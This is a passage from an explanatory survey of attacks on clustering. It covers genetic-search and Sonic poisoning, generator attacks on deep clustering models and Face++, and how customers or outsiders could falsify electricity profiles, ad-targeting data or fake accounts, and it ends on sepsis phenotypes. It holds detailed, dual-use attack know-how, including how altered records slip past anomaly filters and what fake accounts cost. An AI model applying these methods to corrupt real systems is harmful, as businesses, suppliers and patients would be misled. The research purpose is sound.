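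The choice step favours good masks only mildly. Since l mostly lies between 0 and 1, the program is at most about 2.7 times as likely to pick a perfect mask as a useless one. Much of the progress probably comes from a shortcut in which the attacker estimates each cluster's centroid by averaging its records, then lets every value move only in the direction of the target cluster's centroid. For instance, if regulars spend more than occasional buyers, the program only raises an occasional buyer's spending. Without this shortcut, the search was slow and more sensitive to its settings.

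### What the search achieved

The researchers tested the search on three public datasets. They took 800 ankle boots and 800 shirts from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and altered the boots closest to the shirts' centroid. They pushed aeroplanes and then frogs towards cars in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They also pushed posts about baseball towards posts about gun politics in 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion posts.

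The attack targeted k-means, Ward's method and spectral clustering, which groups records by analysing a network of their similarities. For all three, AMI fell steadily as the attacker altered more records by larger amounts. k-means was more robust than spectral clustering. On the discussion posts, the attack also succeeded against more careful procedures that run k-means 20 times, or spectral clustering three times, and keep the result with the best silhouette score.

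Some of these attacks could alter a very large share of the data. On the clothing pictures, the attacker could alter up to 60% of the boots, which is 30% of the whole dataset.

In a harder version of the clothing test, the attacker had no access to the target's data. The researchers designed the altered images using one sample of 1,600 pictures, and the attack still damaged the clusters when they tried it on another sample from the same collection.

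Cinà and colleagues also restricted the program to altering one record so that they could compare it with the earlier spill-over attack, which likewise needs no knowledge of the algorithm. The table shows the results when both attacks had the same limit on the size of a change. The genetic figures are averages.

| Data | Values changed, spill-over attack | Values changed, genetic search | Records that switched, spill-over attack | Records that switched, genetic search |
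|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images, 4 to 1 | 14 | 7 | 24 | 24 |
| Larger digit images, 4 to 1 | 152 | 75 | 11 | 12 |
| Larger digit images, 3 to 2 | 413 | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Wheat kernels | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hand postures | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The genetic search did at least as much damage with far fewer changes. It also kept every pixel within the brightness range an image file allows, which the earlier attack did not. When restricted to that range, the earlier attack moved 9 records instead of 11 on the larger 4-to-1 images.

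However, unlike the earlier attack, the genetic search didn't have to produce a record that avoided looking like an outlier. On the 3-to-2 images, the search changed about 30 of 784 pixels by up to 145 brightness levels out of 255. These changes could show up as specks on the digit, and a simple check for unusual records might catch the altered images.

### Avoiding repeated clustering

Each query makes the algorithm cluster the entire dataset again, which is slow when the dataset is large. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) saves time by relying on the fact that an attacker usually alters only a small share of the records, so the distances between all the other records stay the same from one attempt to the next.

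Their attack, Sonic, uses FISHDBC, a fast imitation of the target algorithm that can add records to an existing clustering without starting over. Sonic clusters the unaltered records once and saves the result. For each attempt, it copies the saved clustering, adds the altered records and checks how the groups have changed. The genetic search is otherwise much like the one above and also runs for 110 rounds. At the end, the attacker gives the altered records to the real algorithm.

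The main target was HDBSCAN, a version of DBSCAN that chooses a suitable radius for each part of the data. On digit images with 1% of the records altered, Sonic was 27 times faster on average than a search that reruns HDBSCAN each time. With 10% altered, it was eight to ten times faster. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 84 times faster with 1% altered and 22 times faster with 10% altered. The two searches did similar damage.

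Sonic is not fully black-box, because its attacker knows the target algorithm and chooses a matching imitation. Villani and colleagues therefore also tested what happens if the attacker guesses wrong. They designed altered records against the imitation of HDBSCAN and gave them to six algorithms. The table shows the AMI between the groups before and after the attack, where 1 means the groups did not change. The attacks that altered 10% of records also allowed larger changes to each value.

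| Target algorithm | Digits, 1% altered | Digits, 10% altered | Posts, 5% altered | Posts, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward's method | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The attack transferred almost perfectly to DBSCAN and single linkage. Sonic's mutations push each record towards its nearest neighbour in the other cluster, which tends to build bridges between the clusters, and both algorithms are vulnerable to bridges. The other three algorithms don't follow chains of neighbours, which probably explains why the attack worked less well on them.

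But an attack designed for Ward's method does more damage. On the discussion posts with 10% altered, a direct attack lowered the method's AMI to 0.58, while the transferred attack left it at 0.93. An attacker who guesses the wrong type of algorithm can therefore lose most of the effect. On the digits with 1% altered, even the direct attack left Ward's method with an AMI of 0.98.

### Attacking a frozen deep model

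Against a frozen model, the attacker has to alter every record they want the model to misplace. In their 2022 study of deep clustering, Chhabra and colleagues automated this with a second neural network, a *generator*. It takes an image x and produces a faint pattern G(x) to add to it. Training the generator involves three terms:

- The attack term is the average of ‖M − C(x + G(x))‖. M is the list of probabilities that the clustering model gives for the original image, one for each cluster, and C(x + G(x)) is the list for the altered image. The term grows as the two lists move apart.
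- The size term is the average of min(L − ‖G(x)‖, 0), where L is the limit on the pattern's strength. It is zero while the pattern stays within the limit and negative when the pattern exceeds it.
- The realism term is the average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))). D is a third network, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that an image is an unaltered original.

The discriminator learns to make the realism term large by telling altered images from originals. The generator learns to minimize

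realism − a × attack − c × size,

where a and c are weights that the attacker chooses. It can lower this total by changing the cluster probabilities or by fooling the discriminator, while exceeding the limit raises it. The attacker needs no correct labels. The generator simply pushes each image away from its original cluster, which is a mistake by the model whenever the original cluster was right.

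The researchers attacked six models on three image collections. The table shows NMI against the correct groups on STL-10, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| RUC | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| CC | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| NNM | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| SCAN | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| MiCE | 0.56 | 0.30 |

SPICE was the best clustering model on these collections at the time. After the attack, it put most of the images into the cluster that had contained the cats.

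These scores come from a test in which the attacker altered every image. An attacker who controls 5% of the images sent to a frozen model could corrupt the results for only that 5%, so the overall score would fall much less. The scores therefore aren't comparable with the poisoning results above.

RUC, an add-on used here with SCAN, was meant to resist this kind of attack by training the model partly on deliberately altered images. The attacker had to use stronger patterns against it, but its score still fell from 0.78 to 0.25. The training used alterations designed to fool classifiers, while the generator learned a different kind.

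Chhabra and colleagues also tried using a distance-based anomaly detector to filter out the altered images before they reached the model. In each of 100 trials, they altered 8,000 randomly selected test images. The detector caught an average of 12% of the altered images on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 19% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Its usefulness also depends on how many ordinary images it flags by mistake. The attack limits the size of each alteration, which keeps the altered images close to their originals and makes them harder for such a filter to detect.

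The attack requires a lot of access. The attacker has the dataset and sees the cluster probabilities for every image they submit. Training the generator took about 2,150 to 11,360 queries, depending on the model and the dataset. Each query is a batch of 256 images, so the attacker submits 0.55 million to 2.9 million images in total, although the paper calls the number of queries minimal. Once trained, the generator can alter new images of the same kind without further queries.

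### A commercial service

Face++, a commercial service, groups photographs by the person they show. It returns only the groups, without probabilities, so Chhabra and colleagues couldn't train a generator on it directly. They trained one on a substitute, the open-source model CC, and hoped that the altered images would also fool Face++. Attacks don't always transfer between models. In their tests on open models, images altered to fool SPICE had little effect on CC, and vice versa.

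The photographs came from a public collection with 500 images of each of 28 people. Because of limits on uploads, the researchers sent Face++ only ten images per person, or 280 per run, and averaged the results of ten runs. The service scored an NMI of about 0.97 on the original photographs and about 0.62 on the altered ones.

A score of 0.62 is worse than it appears because NMI doesn't correct for chance. Sorting 280 photographs at random into 28 groups of ten would score about 0.37, so the attack lowered Face++'s score more than halfway from its normal level to that of random grouping.

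The test shows that an outsider can damage a real service without knowing its algorithm or seeing any probabilities. But the attacker altered all 280 photographs and had trained the substitute on the collection they came from. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may often lack the model's training data.

An attacker who can contribute training images may need no queries. In the backdoor attack by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker alters between 5% and 20% of the training images and never has to contact the finished model. The damage comes from the training, since the added pattern barely affects a model trained on clean images. On one collection, it lowered such a model's accuracy from 89.5% to 89.0%. In principle the attacker knows no labels, but in the main experiments each category of image had its own pattern, which an attacker could arrange only by knowing the categories.

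### More recent methods

Recent attacks on other kinds of clustering have had mixed results. Multi-kernel clustering combines several measures of similarity, often for records with several views, such as a video's images, sound and text. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Kernel Clustering*, attacked eleven such methods by altering 10% of the records in half of their views.

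Their attack also uses a generator, but trains it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for changes that separate records previously clustered together. A stand-in network learns to predict the reward, so the attack needs fewer queries to the real clustering method. The attacker doesn't know the method but can see the internal description it produces for each record, which few companies would show to an outsider.

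In the paper's leading example, the attack lowered a method's NMI from 0.66 to 0.53. Most effects were much smaller. The main results cover four methods on six datasets, and in 14 of the 24 combinations NMI fell by less than 0.01 or rose. The paper also reports that a method designed to handle noisy data dropped to 0.016, but it had scored only 0.049 before the attack.

Some of the differences may be due to chance, because these methods usually end with a k-means step that depends on random starting points. On one image dataset, an attack aimed directly at a method called SMKKM lowered its NMI by 0.005, while an attack designed for a different method lowered it by 0.056.

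Other recent methods group images with the help of vision-language models, which learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures to represent an image and its matching text in similar ways. A clustering method can then use words to separate images that look alike, such as photographs of different dog breeds. *VLM4Cluster* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language-assisted methods with nine that use only images. It fitted every method on clean images and tested it on altered ones, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 levels out of 255.

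After the attack, the best image-only method had an average NMI of 0.565 over 15 datasets. Three language-assisted methods matched or beat the best image-only results on NMI, ARI and accuracy. But language didn't consistently reduce the share of performance that a method lost, and several language-assisted methods lost more than 40% of their ARI. Much of their advantage under attack may therefore come from starting with higher scores. For example, a method that falls from 0.80 to 0.60 loses the same share as one that falls from 0.60 to 0.45, but it still scores higher after the attack.

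These figures aren't directly comparable with SPICE's fall from 0.87 to 0.14, because the attack, the datasets and the size of the changes all differ. But all seventeen methods in the comparison relied on the same publicly available model to describe the images. An attacker who can distort that model's descriptions may not need to know which clustering method uses them.

### What an outsider would have

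A competitor who wants to disrupt a shop's private customer segments could probably guess the clustering algorithm, since k-means is so common, or practise the attack on several likely algorithms. If the shop uses a public image model to group product photographs, the competitor could download the same model.

The shop's data is harder to get. The clothing test by Cinà and colleagues suggests that similar data can be enough, but both of its samples came from the same collection. A competitor's customers may differ from the shop's in ways that shift the boundaries between segments, and an attack that depends on records close to a boundary could then fail.

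Queries would be an even bigger obstacle. The genetic search needs 110 of them, and each must return every customer's group. A shop that refits its segments once a month would take more than nine years to provide 110 results. The competitor would see only the offers sent to their own accounts, and no cluster probabilities. They would also need 2,000 accounts to alter 1% of the records in a shop with 200,000 customers.

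A service such as Face++ is much more exposed, because anyone can upload a whole collection and see how the service groups it. A shop whose customer table has leaked is also much more exposed. An employee or contractor with a copy could run the search on their own computer as often as they liked, without querying the shop, and would then need only enough accounts to carry out the attack it found.

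An ordinary customer does not know the algorithm, but may not need to. Someone who only wants a coupon can change their own orders and see which offers arrive.

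## Can customers be moved into the wrong segment?

Customers can often move themselves into the wrong segment, because their segment depends on behaviour they control. In the imaginary shop, Dan gets his coupon by placing some of his orders through a second account. A real customer's potential gain depends on how the company uses the segments. Electricity is the clearest case, because researchers have proposed basing customers' prices on their cluster.

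### Electricity priced by cluster

Electricity costs more to produce at some hours than at others, so a household that cooks and washes at six in the evening costs its supplier more than one that uses the same amount of electricity at night. *Economic information from Smart Meter* (2017) argues that households with the same daily pattern of use should pay the same average rate. A supplier could then cluster households by pattern and charge each cluster one rate.

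A household's *load profile* is a list of 24 numbers, d₁ to d₂₄, giving the share of the day's electricity that it uses in each hour. If electricity costs pₜ in hour t, the household's fair rate is

d₁p₁ + d₂p₂ + … + d₂₄p₂₄.

The cluster's rate is the same sum worked out for its centroid.

Suppose electricity costs a supplier 30 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) at peak times and 10 cents otherwise. Customers are split into two clusters, with centroids at 60% and 30% peak use, and each cluster pays the average cost at its centroid, which is 22 or 16 cents per kWh. The border between the clusters is at 45%. A household that uses 10 kWh a day, 46% of it at peak times, falls in the expensive cluster and pays $2.20 a day. If it moves 0.2 kWh of washing to an off-peak hour, its peak share drops to 44% and its daily bill to $1.60. The supplier's costs fall by 4 cents, but its revenue falls by 60 cents.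 Supplying the household costs about 19 cents per kWh before and after the change, so it paid too much at first and now pays too little.

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Data Driven Pricing Schemes*, call this *disguising*. They measure it by how far a household must move towards the centroid of a cheaper cluster. A household with profile d that moves a fraction μ of the way to centroid c has the new profile (1 − μ)d + μc. It has switched clusters once this new profile is at least as close to c as to its old centroid. A household "has the ability to disguise" at a threshold θ if it can reach a cheaper cluster with μ ≤ θ.

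The household in the example started 16 percentage points from the cheaper centroid and moved 2 points closer, so its μ was 12.5%, although it shifted only 2% of its electricity to different hours. The share of electricity shifted can never exceed μ.

### What a small shift could earn

Cui and colleagues tested the idea on meter data from about 40 American households between May and August 2015. They treated every day of every household as a separate customer, which gave them 3,155 load profiles, and sorted these into 30 clusters with k-means. (They measured distance by adding up the hourly differences instead of squaring them.)

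No profile could reach a cheaper cluster with a shift of less than 0.8%, which is about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour for a household that uses 30 kWh a day. Some clusters were much easier to leave than others. In one, no profile could switch within the range of small shifts examined, up to 15%, while in another the number that could switch kept growing as larger shifts were allowed.

The average gain was higher at a threshold of 1% than at 50%. This is possible because the rate drops all at once at the cluster border, so a household that has just crossed it gains nothing by going further. A higher threshold also includes households whose nearest cheaper cluster is only slightly cheaper, which lowers the average. The peak at 1% is probably an average over few profiles, since none could switch below 0.8%.

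Cui and colleagues worry that such easy gains would discourage customers from making the larger changes that lower the cost of supply. But when they let households move more than 40% of the way to another centroid, the day's peak total demand rose sharply because so many households moved their consumption into the same hours. The rates in the simulation did not reflect this increase.

These results come from a simulation that makes disguising a profile look easier than it would be. It assumes that every customer knows the centroid and price of every cluster, and it ignores the inconvenience of doing the washing later and the cost of a battery. A household would also have to know during the day that its profile was about to fall just on the wrong side of a cluster border, and the researchers leave open whether the same household could keep disguising its profile day after day. Their test compares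 only the old and new centroids, so some of the disguised profiles might have landed in a third cluster.

It is also unclear how many suppliers would be exposed. *Multiple Dynamic Pricing for Demand Response with Adaptive Clustering-based Customer Segmentation* (2021) is a research design that proposes separate prices for clusters of smart-meter customers. *How an electricity supplier expanded its tariff offerings*, a case study by the vendor Visplore, describes an unnamed supplier that used smart-meter clusters to develop new tariffs. Using clusters to design tariffs is much safer than letting an algorithm assign each household a price if customers choose their own tariff, because being moved into another cluster then doesn't change their bill.

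### Clustering on cost

The loophole exists because two households on either side of a cluster border can have almost the same fair rate, which is the cost they cause, and still pay very different prices. A follow-up paper, *Robust Data-driven Profile-based Pricing Schemes* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2019), proposes clustering households directly on their fair rate rather than on the shape of their load profile.

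Suppose that no household's fair rate differs from its cluster's price by more than ρ. Then a household that moves at most a fraction θ of the way to another centroid can't lower its price by more than

ρ(1 + 1/(1 − θ)).

To prove the bound, let m be the household's fair rate and q the new cluster's price. After the move, the fair rate is (1 − μ)m + μq, which must lie within ρ of q because the household now belongs to that cluster. The two differ by (1 − μ)(m − q), so m is within ρ/(1 − μ) of q, and therefore within ρ/(1 − θ). The household's old price was also within ρ of m, so the old and new prices differ by at most ρ + ρ/(1 − θ).

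With ρ at 0.5 cents and θ at 0.1, the bound is 0.5 × (1 + 1/0.9), or about 1.06 cents per kWh. For a household that uses 10 kWh a day, this is about 11 cents a day, compared with 60 cents in the example. The bound is still 1 cent per kWh when θ is close to zero, so tiny shifts can earn a little. The supplier can make the gain as small as it likes by choosing a smaller ρ, but it then needs more clusters.

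A simple program forms the clusters. It sorts the households by fair rate, puts every household within 2ρ of the lowest rate into the first cluster, and starts the next cluster with the first household left over. Cui and colleagues proved that no other method needs fewer clusters to keep every household's fair rate within ρ of its price. In their simulations, the method needed about 20 clusters, however many profiles they added. Splitting the old load-shape clusters until they met the same requirement produced hundreds.

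The paper sets a cluster's price at the fair rate of its centroid, which is an average, but doesn't address the fact that this can put a household's price more than the permitted 0.5 cents from its fair rate. If ten households in a cluster have a fair rate of 10 cents and one has a rate of 11, the average is 10.09 cents, which is 0.91 cents below the last household's fair rate. The supplier should therefore charge the middle of each cluster's range, which here is 10.5 cents.

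The scheme also has the practical drawback that customers learn their exact rate only after the day is over, because the hourly costs depend on how much electricity everyone uses. Cui and colleagues suggest giving them an estimate based on forecasts. The clusters only reduce the number of different rates, and a supplier that can work out each customer's fair rate could simply charge that instead. Each household's bill would then be the same as if it had paid the going price in every hour, and there would be no cluster borders to cross.

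### Falsified consumption

No public case shows a household disguising itself in this way, but companies have falsified their electricity use for money. A programme in New England paid large customers for using less than their usual load, or baseline. According to the US energy regulator FERC (2020), the Lincoln paper mill inflated its baseline so that running its own generators as usual looked like a reduction. FERC's staff recommended a $4.4 million penalty and the return of about $379,000. Akin Gump's *FERC orders civil penalties and disgorgement* reports that a second mill, Rumford, agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give up $2.8 million in profits without admitting or denying the allegations.

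The programme compared each mill with its own past consumption, so it did not use clustering. But the case shows that some customers will change their recorded behaviour when a formula rewards them for it.

Someone other than the customer can also create a false record. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2025) approved a settlement of an investigation into whether an energy company, Voltus, had signed customers up for a similar programme without their knowledge. Voltus neither admitted nor denied a violation.

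### Profiles falsified by a third party

Most research on third parties comes from online advertising, where companies use people's browsing to choose who sees an ad. A website's owner earns more if visitors seem interested in expensive products. *Your Online Interests* (Meng, Xing and colleagues, 2014) showed that a dishonest owner could create that impression by making visitors' browsers load other companies' pages without their noticing.

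They tested this on DoubleClick, one of the largest advertising exchanges, by replaying the browsing histories of 619 real people. The attack affected two kinds of advertising:

- *Re-marketing* shows a company's ads to people who have visited its website. Without the attack, about 2% of the ads came from the companies the researchers had picked. After false visits to a single company's site, this rose to 56% on average and 74% at most. With five companies it was 88% on average.
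- *Behavioural targeting* uses interests inferred from browsing, such as health or sport. Here the attack was much weaker and raised the share of ads from the chosen category by at most 12 percentage points.

The researchers then used published figures on relative ad prices to estimate what 19 real websites would have earned. On average, combining both methods raised estimated revenue by 34%, while behavioural targeting alone raised it by only 2% and made little difference at almost 80% of the sites.

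*Take This Personally*, by Xing, Meng and colleagues, describes an earlier attack of this kind on recommendations. The attack added false entries to people's histories on YouTube, Amazon and Google. On new YouTube accounts, videos from the promoted channel filled both personalized slots in every test. A new account has no other history to outweigh the false entries, and the same is probably true of new customers in a segmentation.

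In *AdBudgetKiller*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2018) created false browsing profiles that looked like promising customers of a particular shop. The shop then paid to show ads to these profiles, which had no real customers behind them. The researchers worked out which behaviour triggered the ads of 254 out of 291 online shops. Most of these shops targeted people who had looked at a product or put something in their cart.

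To measure the damage, the researchers set up their own coffee shop with a weekly advertising budget of $150. In the most expensive test, nine machines used up $142.81 of it within an hour, and running the attack cost between 1% and 7% of the money it wasted. Three real companies agreed to a ten-minute test with a single machine. The researchers used the results and average ad prices to estimate that the companies would have lost between $47 and $156 an hour.

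These studies show that outsiders can falsify profile data on a commercial scale, but not that anyone has attacked customer clusters. Re-marketing used lists of visitors, behavioural targeting used a fixed set of interest categories, and the shops in *AdBudgetKiller* used simple rules about pages and carts. In that study, only the researchers used clustering, to sort each shop's web pages by type.

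False profiles could still harm a shop that does use clustering. Profiles that a program generates to satisfy one rule tend to be similar, so they could form the kind of tight group that threatens small segments (see "How few altered records can change the groups?").

### Fake accounts today

Fake visitors are common. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of bot to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Fraud0, which sells bot detection, estimates that about 21% of website visits are invalid (iBusiness, 2026, *Jeder fünfte Websitebesuch ungültig*). The research firm Adalytics found signs that advertisers had paid for ads shown to bots that identified themselves as bots. Some of these advertisers said they were spending millions of dollars a year on services meant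 to prevent this.

Bots may also affect *lookalike audiences*, which an advertising platform builds by looking for people who resemble those on an advertiser's customer list. If the list contains bots, the platform may look for more bots. Protect Ads' *Building Cleaner Audiences and Better Retargeting With Fraud-Free Clicks* makes this claim, but it is weak evidence because it is a sales page from a company that sells a filter for bot clicks. A press release, MyPressportal's *AI-driven ad optimisation is rewarding conversion-event fraud via hidden Android app activity* (2026), describes companies phoning people who had supposedly asked for a call but knew nothing about it. An automated advertising system that learns from such records could target the wrong people.

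None of these reports mentions clustering, and there seems to be no documented case in which fake accounts changed a company's customer clusters. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because such damage is hard to notice.

The closest recent experiments are on recommender systems. *IndirectAD* (2025) used fake accounts to get a product recommended to a chosen group of users. The attack needed relatively few accounts, but the study left out the cost of registering them and the checks a real platform would run.

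*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025) cites prices of about $0.30 for a fake Facebook or X account and $0.03 for a Google account with a verified phone number. At $0.30 each, the 2,000 accounts in the earlier example of a competitor attacking a shop would cost $600. But a shop clusters people by what they buy, so the fake accounts would also have to place orders. One $20 order per account would add $40,000, minus whatever the attacker could get back by returning the goods. Segments based on page views or registration forms are therefore far cheaper to attack than segments based on purchases.

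### Why customers might misreport

Companies seldom ask whether customers have a reason to give false data. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Segmentation, Incentives and Privacy*, find this surprising, since people can refuse cookies, lie on a registration form or avoid buying certain things. *Proportionally Representative Clustering* (2023) notes that most work on clustering assumes honest data.

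A customer can gain by lying even when the company only wants to please everyone. Suppose a travel site designs one offer for three customers whose ideal hotels cost $60, $80 and $130 a night, and bases it on the average, $90. If the third customer pretends to want a $250 hotel, the average becomes $130, which is what that customer wanted. Using the median would prevent this, because it stays at $80 for any price above $80 that the third customer claims to want.

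With several segments, a lie can also change which customers belong to which segment. *Strategyproof Facility Location in Perturbation Stable Instances* (2021) studies this for the related problem of placing several facilities, such as libraries, near the people who use them. If the groups are far enough apart and nobody is in a group alone, a lie can benefit the liar only if it makes the groups look less clearly separated than they should be, and the operator can check for that. Real customer segments are rarely so distinct. But lies by a minority of customers may do little harm overall. In *Strategic Facility Location with Limited Liars* (2026), the outcome stays close to the best possible one even if 20% to 40% of the participants lie in their own interest.

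Nissim and colleagues designed a way of choosing segments that makes large lies unprofitable. Each customer reports a list of attributes, and the company chooses a fixed number of representative customers and designs one ad for each. Everyone sees the ad for the representative closest to what they reported. The company picks the representatives at random, in one of two ways:

1. Usually, it favours sets of representatives that suit the reported data well. One person's report barely changes the odds, so the gain from a lie is small and grows at most in proportion to the size of the lie.
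2. Occasionally, it ignores the data and picks two representatives that differ in a single attribute. Reports now decide only who sees which ad, so a lie can only get the liar a less suitable one. The expected loss grows at least with the square of the lie.

Suppose a customer who tells a lie of size x gains at most 0.02x from the first method and loses at least 0.2x² from the second, after allowing for how often the company uses each. The customer then can't benefit from a lie larger than 0.1. With many customers, the company can use the second method rarely enough that its segments are almost as good as they would be with honest data.

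The method occasionally chooses useless segments on purpose, which few marketing departments would accept, and the paper offers only theory. It also assumes that customers want an ad that suits them, so that being in the wrong segment punishes them. Dan doesn't mind being in the wrong segment if he gets a coupon, and a household doesn't care whether its electricity cluster describes it well. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge that buyers and sellers have opposing interests in pricing, unlike in their model. The guarantee also covers only one report per person, so it doesn't cover someone who submits 2,000 reports from 2,000 accounts.

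### The cost of keeping up an act

Lying on a form is easier than keeping up false behaviour. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, study a public authority that pays people to travel in a greener way and pays more to those who are harder to persuade. Someone who loves cycling gets nothing for it, so they might pretend to be a committed driver.

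If the authority believed whatever people declared, the cyclist could claim to be a driver, keep cycling and collect the money. If it learned from people's trips instead, the cyclist would have to leave the bike at home most of the time to pass as a driver, giving up both the preferred way to travel and the payments for cycling. A simulation of both cases used three types of traveller based on data from London and payments of £0, £0.10 and £0.90. Pretending left travellers better off when the authority relied on what they declared, but worse off when it learned from their trips.

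The paper also proves a limit on the gain. Let C be the smallest cost of pretending for one round, R the difference in value between the highest and lowest payments, and E a measure of how much a single choice can reveal about a person's type. Pretending can't pay in any round t for which

t < 1 + (2/E)(C/R)².

If C is a fifth of R and E is 0.02, the theorem's guarantee covers only the first four rounds, because after that people have had more time to fool the authority. The model also fixes the types in advance, so it is not clustering. It lets people imitate only one complete type, whereas a cleverer cyclist might drive just often enough to be taken for a driver.

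The households in Cui and colleagues' study do roughly that. A household near a border only has to run the washing machine later, while the cyclist has to live like a different person. So the effort of pretending protects customers' segments well when the segments are far apart, but hardly at all near a border.

### Does a wrong segment matter?

Putting a customer in the wrong segment usually does little harm. Dan's coupon would save him $16 on an $80 order, and a runner who sees ads for garden furniture loses nothing. For most shops, people who open a second account to get a new-customer discount are probably a bigger problem than anyone who manipulates the clusters.

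The household in the electricity example saves 60 cents a day. Its supplier's costs also fall, so the supplier loses only 56 cents. If 10,000 out of 100,000 customers did the same all year, the supplier would lose about $2 million. Recovering the money from the other 90,000 would cost each of them about $23 a year, although they had done nothing. If the clusters were refitted, spill-over might also move some of them into a more expensive one.

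A small company can also lose a large share of its resources, as in the example of the coffee shop's advertising budget. Lenders and insurers may use segments to make decisions that matter more than a discount, which is one reason the law limits some kinds of profiling (see "What do laws and safety standards require?").

A company can estimate its exposure by comparing what the customers closest to each border would gain by crossing it with what they would have to do to cross. In the electricity example, a customer would gain 60 cents a day by running the wash later.

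## Could manipulated data change a disease subtype or a patient's treatment?

A single false laboratory value can move a patient into another subtype, and enough false records could change the subtypes themselves. Either change affects treatment only if doctors use the subtype to choose it. In sepsis and a related lung condition, doctors so far do this mainly in clinical trials.

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills about 11 million people a year. In *Sepsis subphenotypes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that most drug trials failed mainly because they treated sepsis as one condition. Many researchers have therefore used clustering to look for subtypes, which they call phenotypes.

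### Four kinds of sepsis

The best-known attempt is the SENECA project, which Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, carried out with records from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. It worked like this:

1. From 1.3 million hospital visits, the researchers selected 20,189 in which the patient had a suspected infection and signs of organ failure within six hours of arrival.
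2. They described each patient by 29 variables, including age, blood pressure, temperature and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. If a variable had several readings in those six hours, they took the most abnormal one.
3. They filled in missing values with statistical estimates and put the variables on comparable scales.
4. They ran *consensus k-means*, which repeats k-means on many random subsets of the patients and counts how often each pair lands in the same cluster. Four clusters gave groups whose members nearly always stayed together.

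The researchers then repeated the clustering on 43,086 later visits to the same hospitals.

| Phenotype | Share of patients | Typical features | Deaths within 28 days, first dataset | Deaths within 28 days, later dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal results | 5% | 9% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, kidney trouble | 13% | 11% |
| γ | 27% | Inflammation, lung trouble | 24% | 9% |
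| δ | 13% | Liver damage, low blood pressure | 40% | 29% |

Seymour and colleagues found similar clinical features and group sizes both times. But the death rate in the γ group fell from 24% to 9%, the same rate as in the α group, so the later γ patients may have differed somewhat from the earlier ones.

### The same method in three other cities

In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) followed the SENECA method as closely as they could on 48,246 hospital visits in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They gave every patient two labels, one from the nearest of the four published SENECA centroids and one from four new clusters formed from patients in the same city. If the phenotypes were universal, the two labels would nearly always match.

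| City | Visits | Variables available | Cohen's κ | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 30,865 | 29 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Oxford | 15,575 | 29 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Oslo | 1,806 | 26 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Both Cohen's κ scores are low, on a scale where 0 means the two labels match no more often than chance would produce and 1 means they always match.

The researchers also labelled the Stockholm patients using four sets of centroids, one each from the Stockholm, Oxford, Oslo and SENECA cohorts. Only 41% of the patients got the same phenotype from all four sets. For the other 59%, the phenotype depended on which cohort's centroids were used.

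Some of this disagreement may come from the data. The European hospitals didn't record "bands", a type of immature white blood cell, so the researchers substituted a different white cell count. All the datasets were missing many values. Yoon and colleagues also fixed the number of clusters at four to match SENECA, although another number might have suited their patients better. Even so, the patients assigned to δ using the SENECA centroids had the highest death rate in all three cities.

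Nobody attacked these data, but tampering would be hard to tell apart from such ordinary differences between honest hospitals.

### How close are patients to a boundary?

Researchers rarely publish how many patients lie close to the boundary between two phenotypes, but they often publish a silhouette score. For one patient, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other patients in the same cluster and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score for a whole clustering is the average over all patients. A score near 1 means tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means that the clusters overlap.

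Sepsis clusterings tend to score low. In *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped 250 patients into two to eight clusters and got scores from 0.12 to 0.26, with the best score at three clusters. In *A multimodal embedding model for sepsis data representation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best of several methods scored 0.14 on 19,526 patients. Scores can be higher with fewer variables. *Association between sensitivity to thyroid hormone and prognosis in septic patients* reports 0.40 for two clusters based only on thyroid hormones.

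At 0.26, a typical patient is only about a quarter closer to their own cluster than to the next one. It is tempting to infer that many patients sit near a boundary, where a slightly altered value would change their phenotype. That is an inference, and two made-up examples show how shaky it is:

- Two round groups of patients differ on 29 independent variables, and their centres are five standard deviations apart. Two patients from the same group still differ a little on every variable, which adds up to a distance of about 7.6. Patients from different groups are about 9.1 apart. The silhouette score is only 0.16, yet about 1% of patients lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the boundary.
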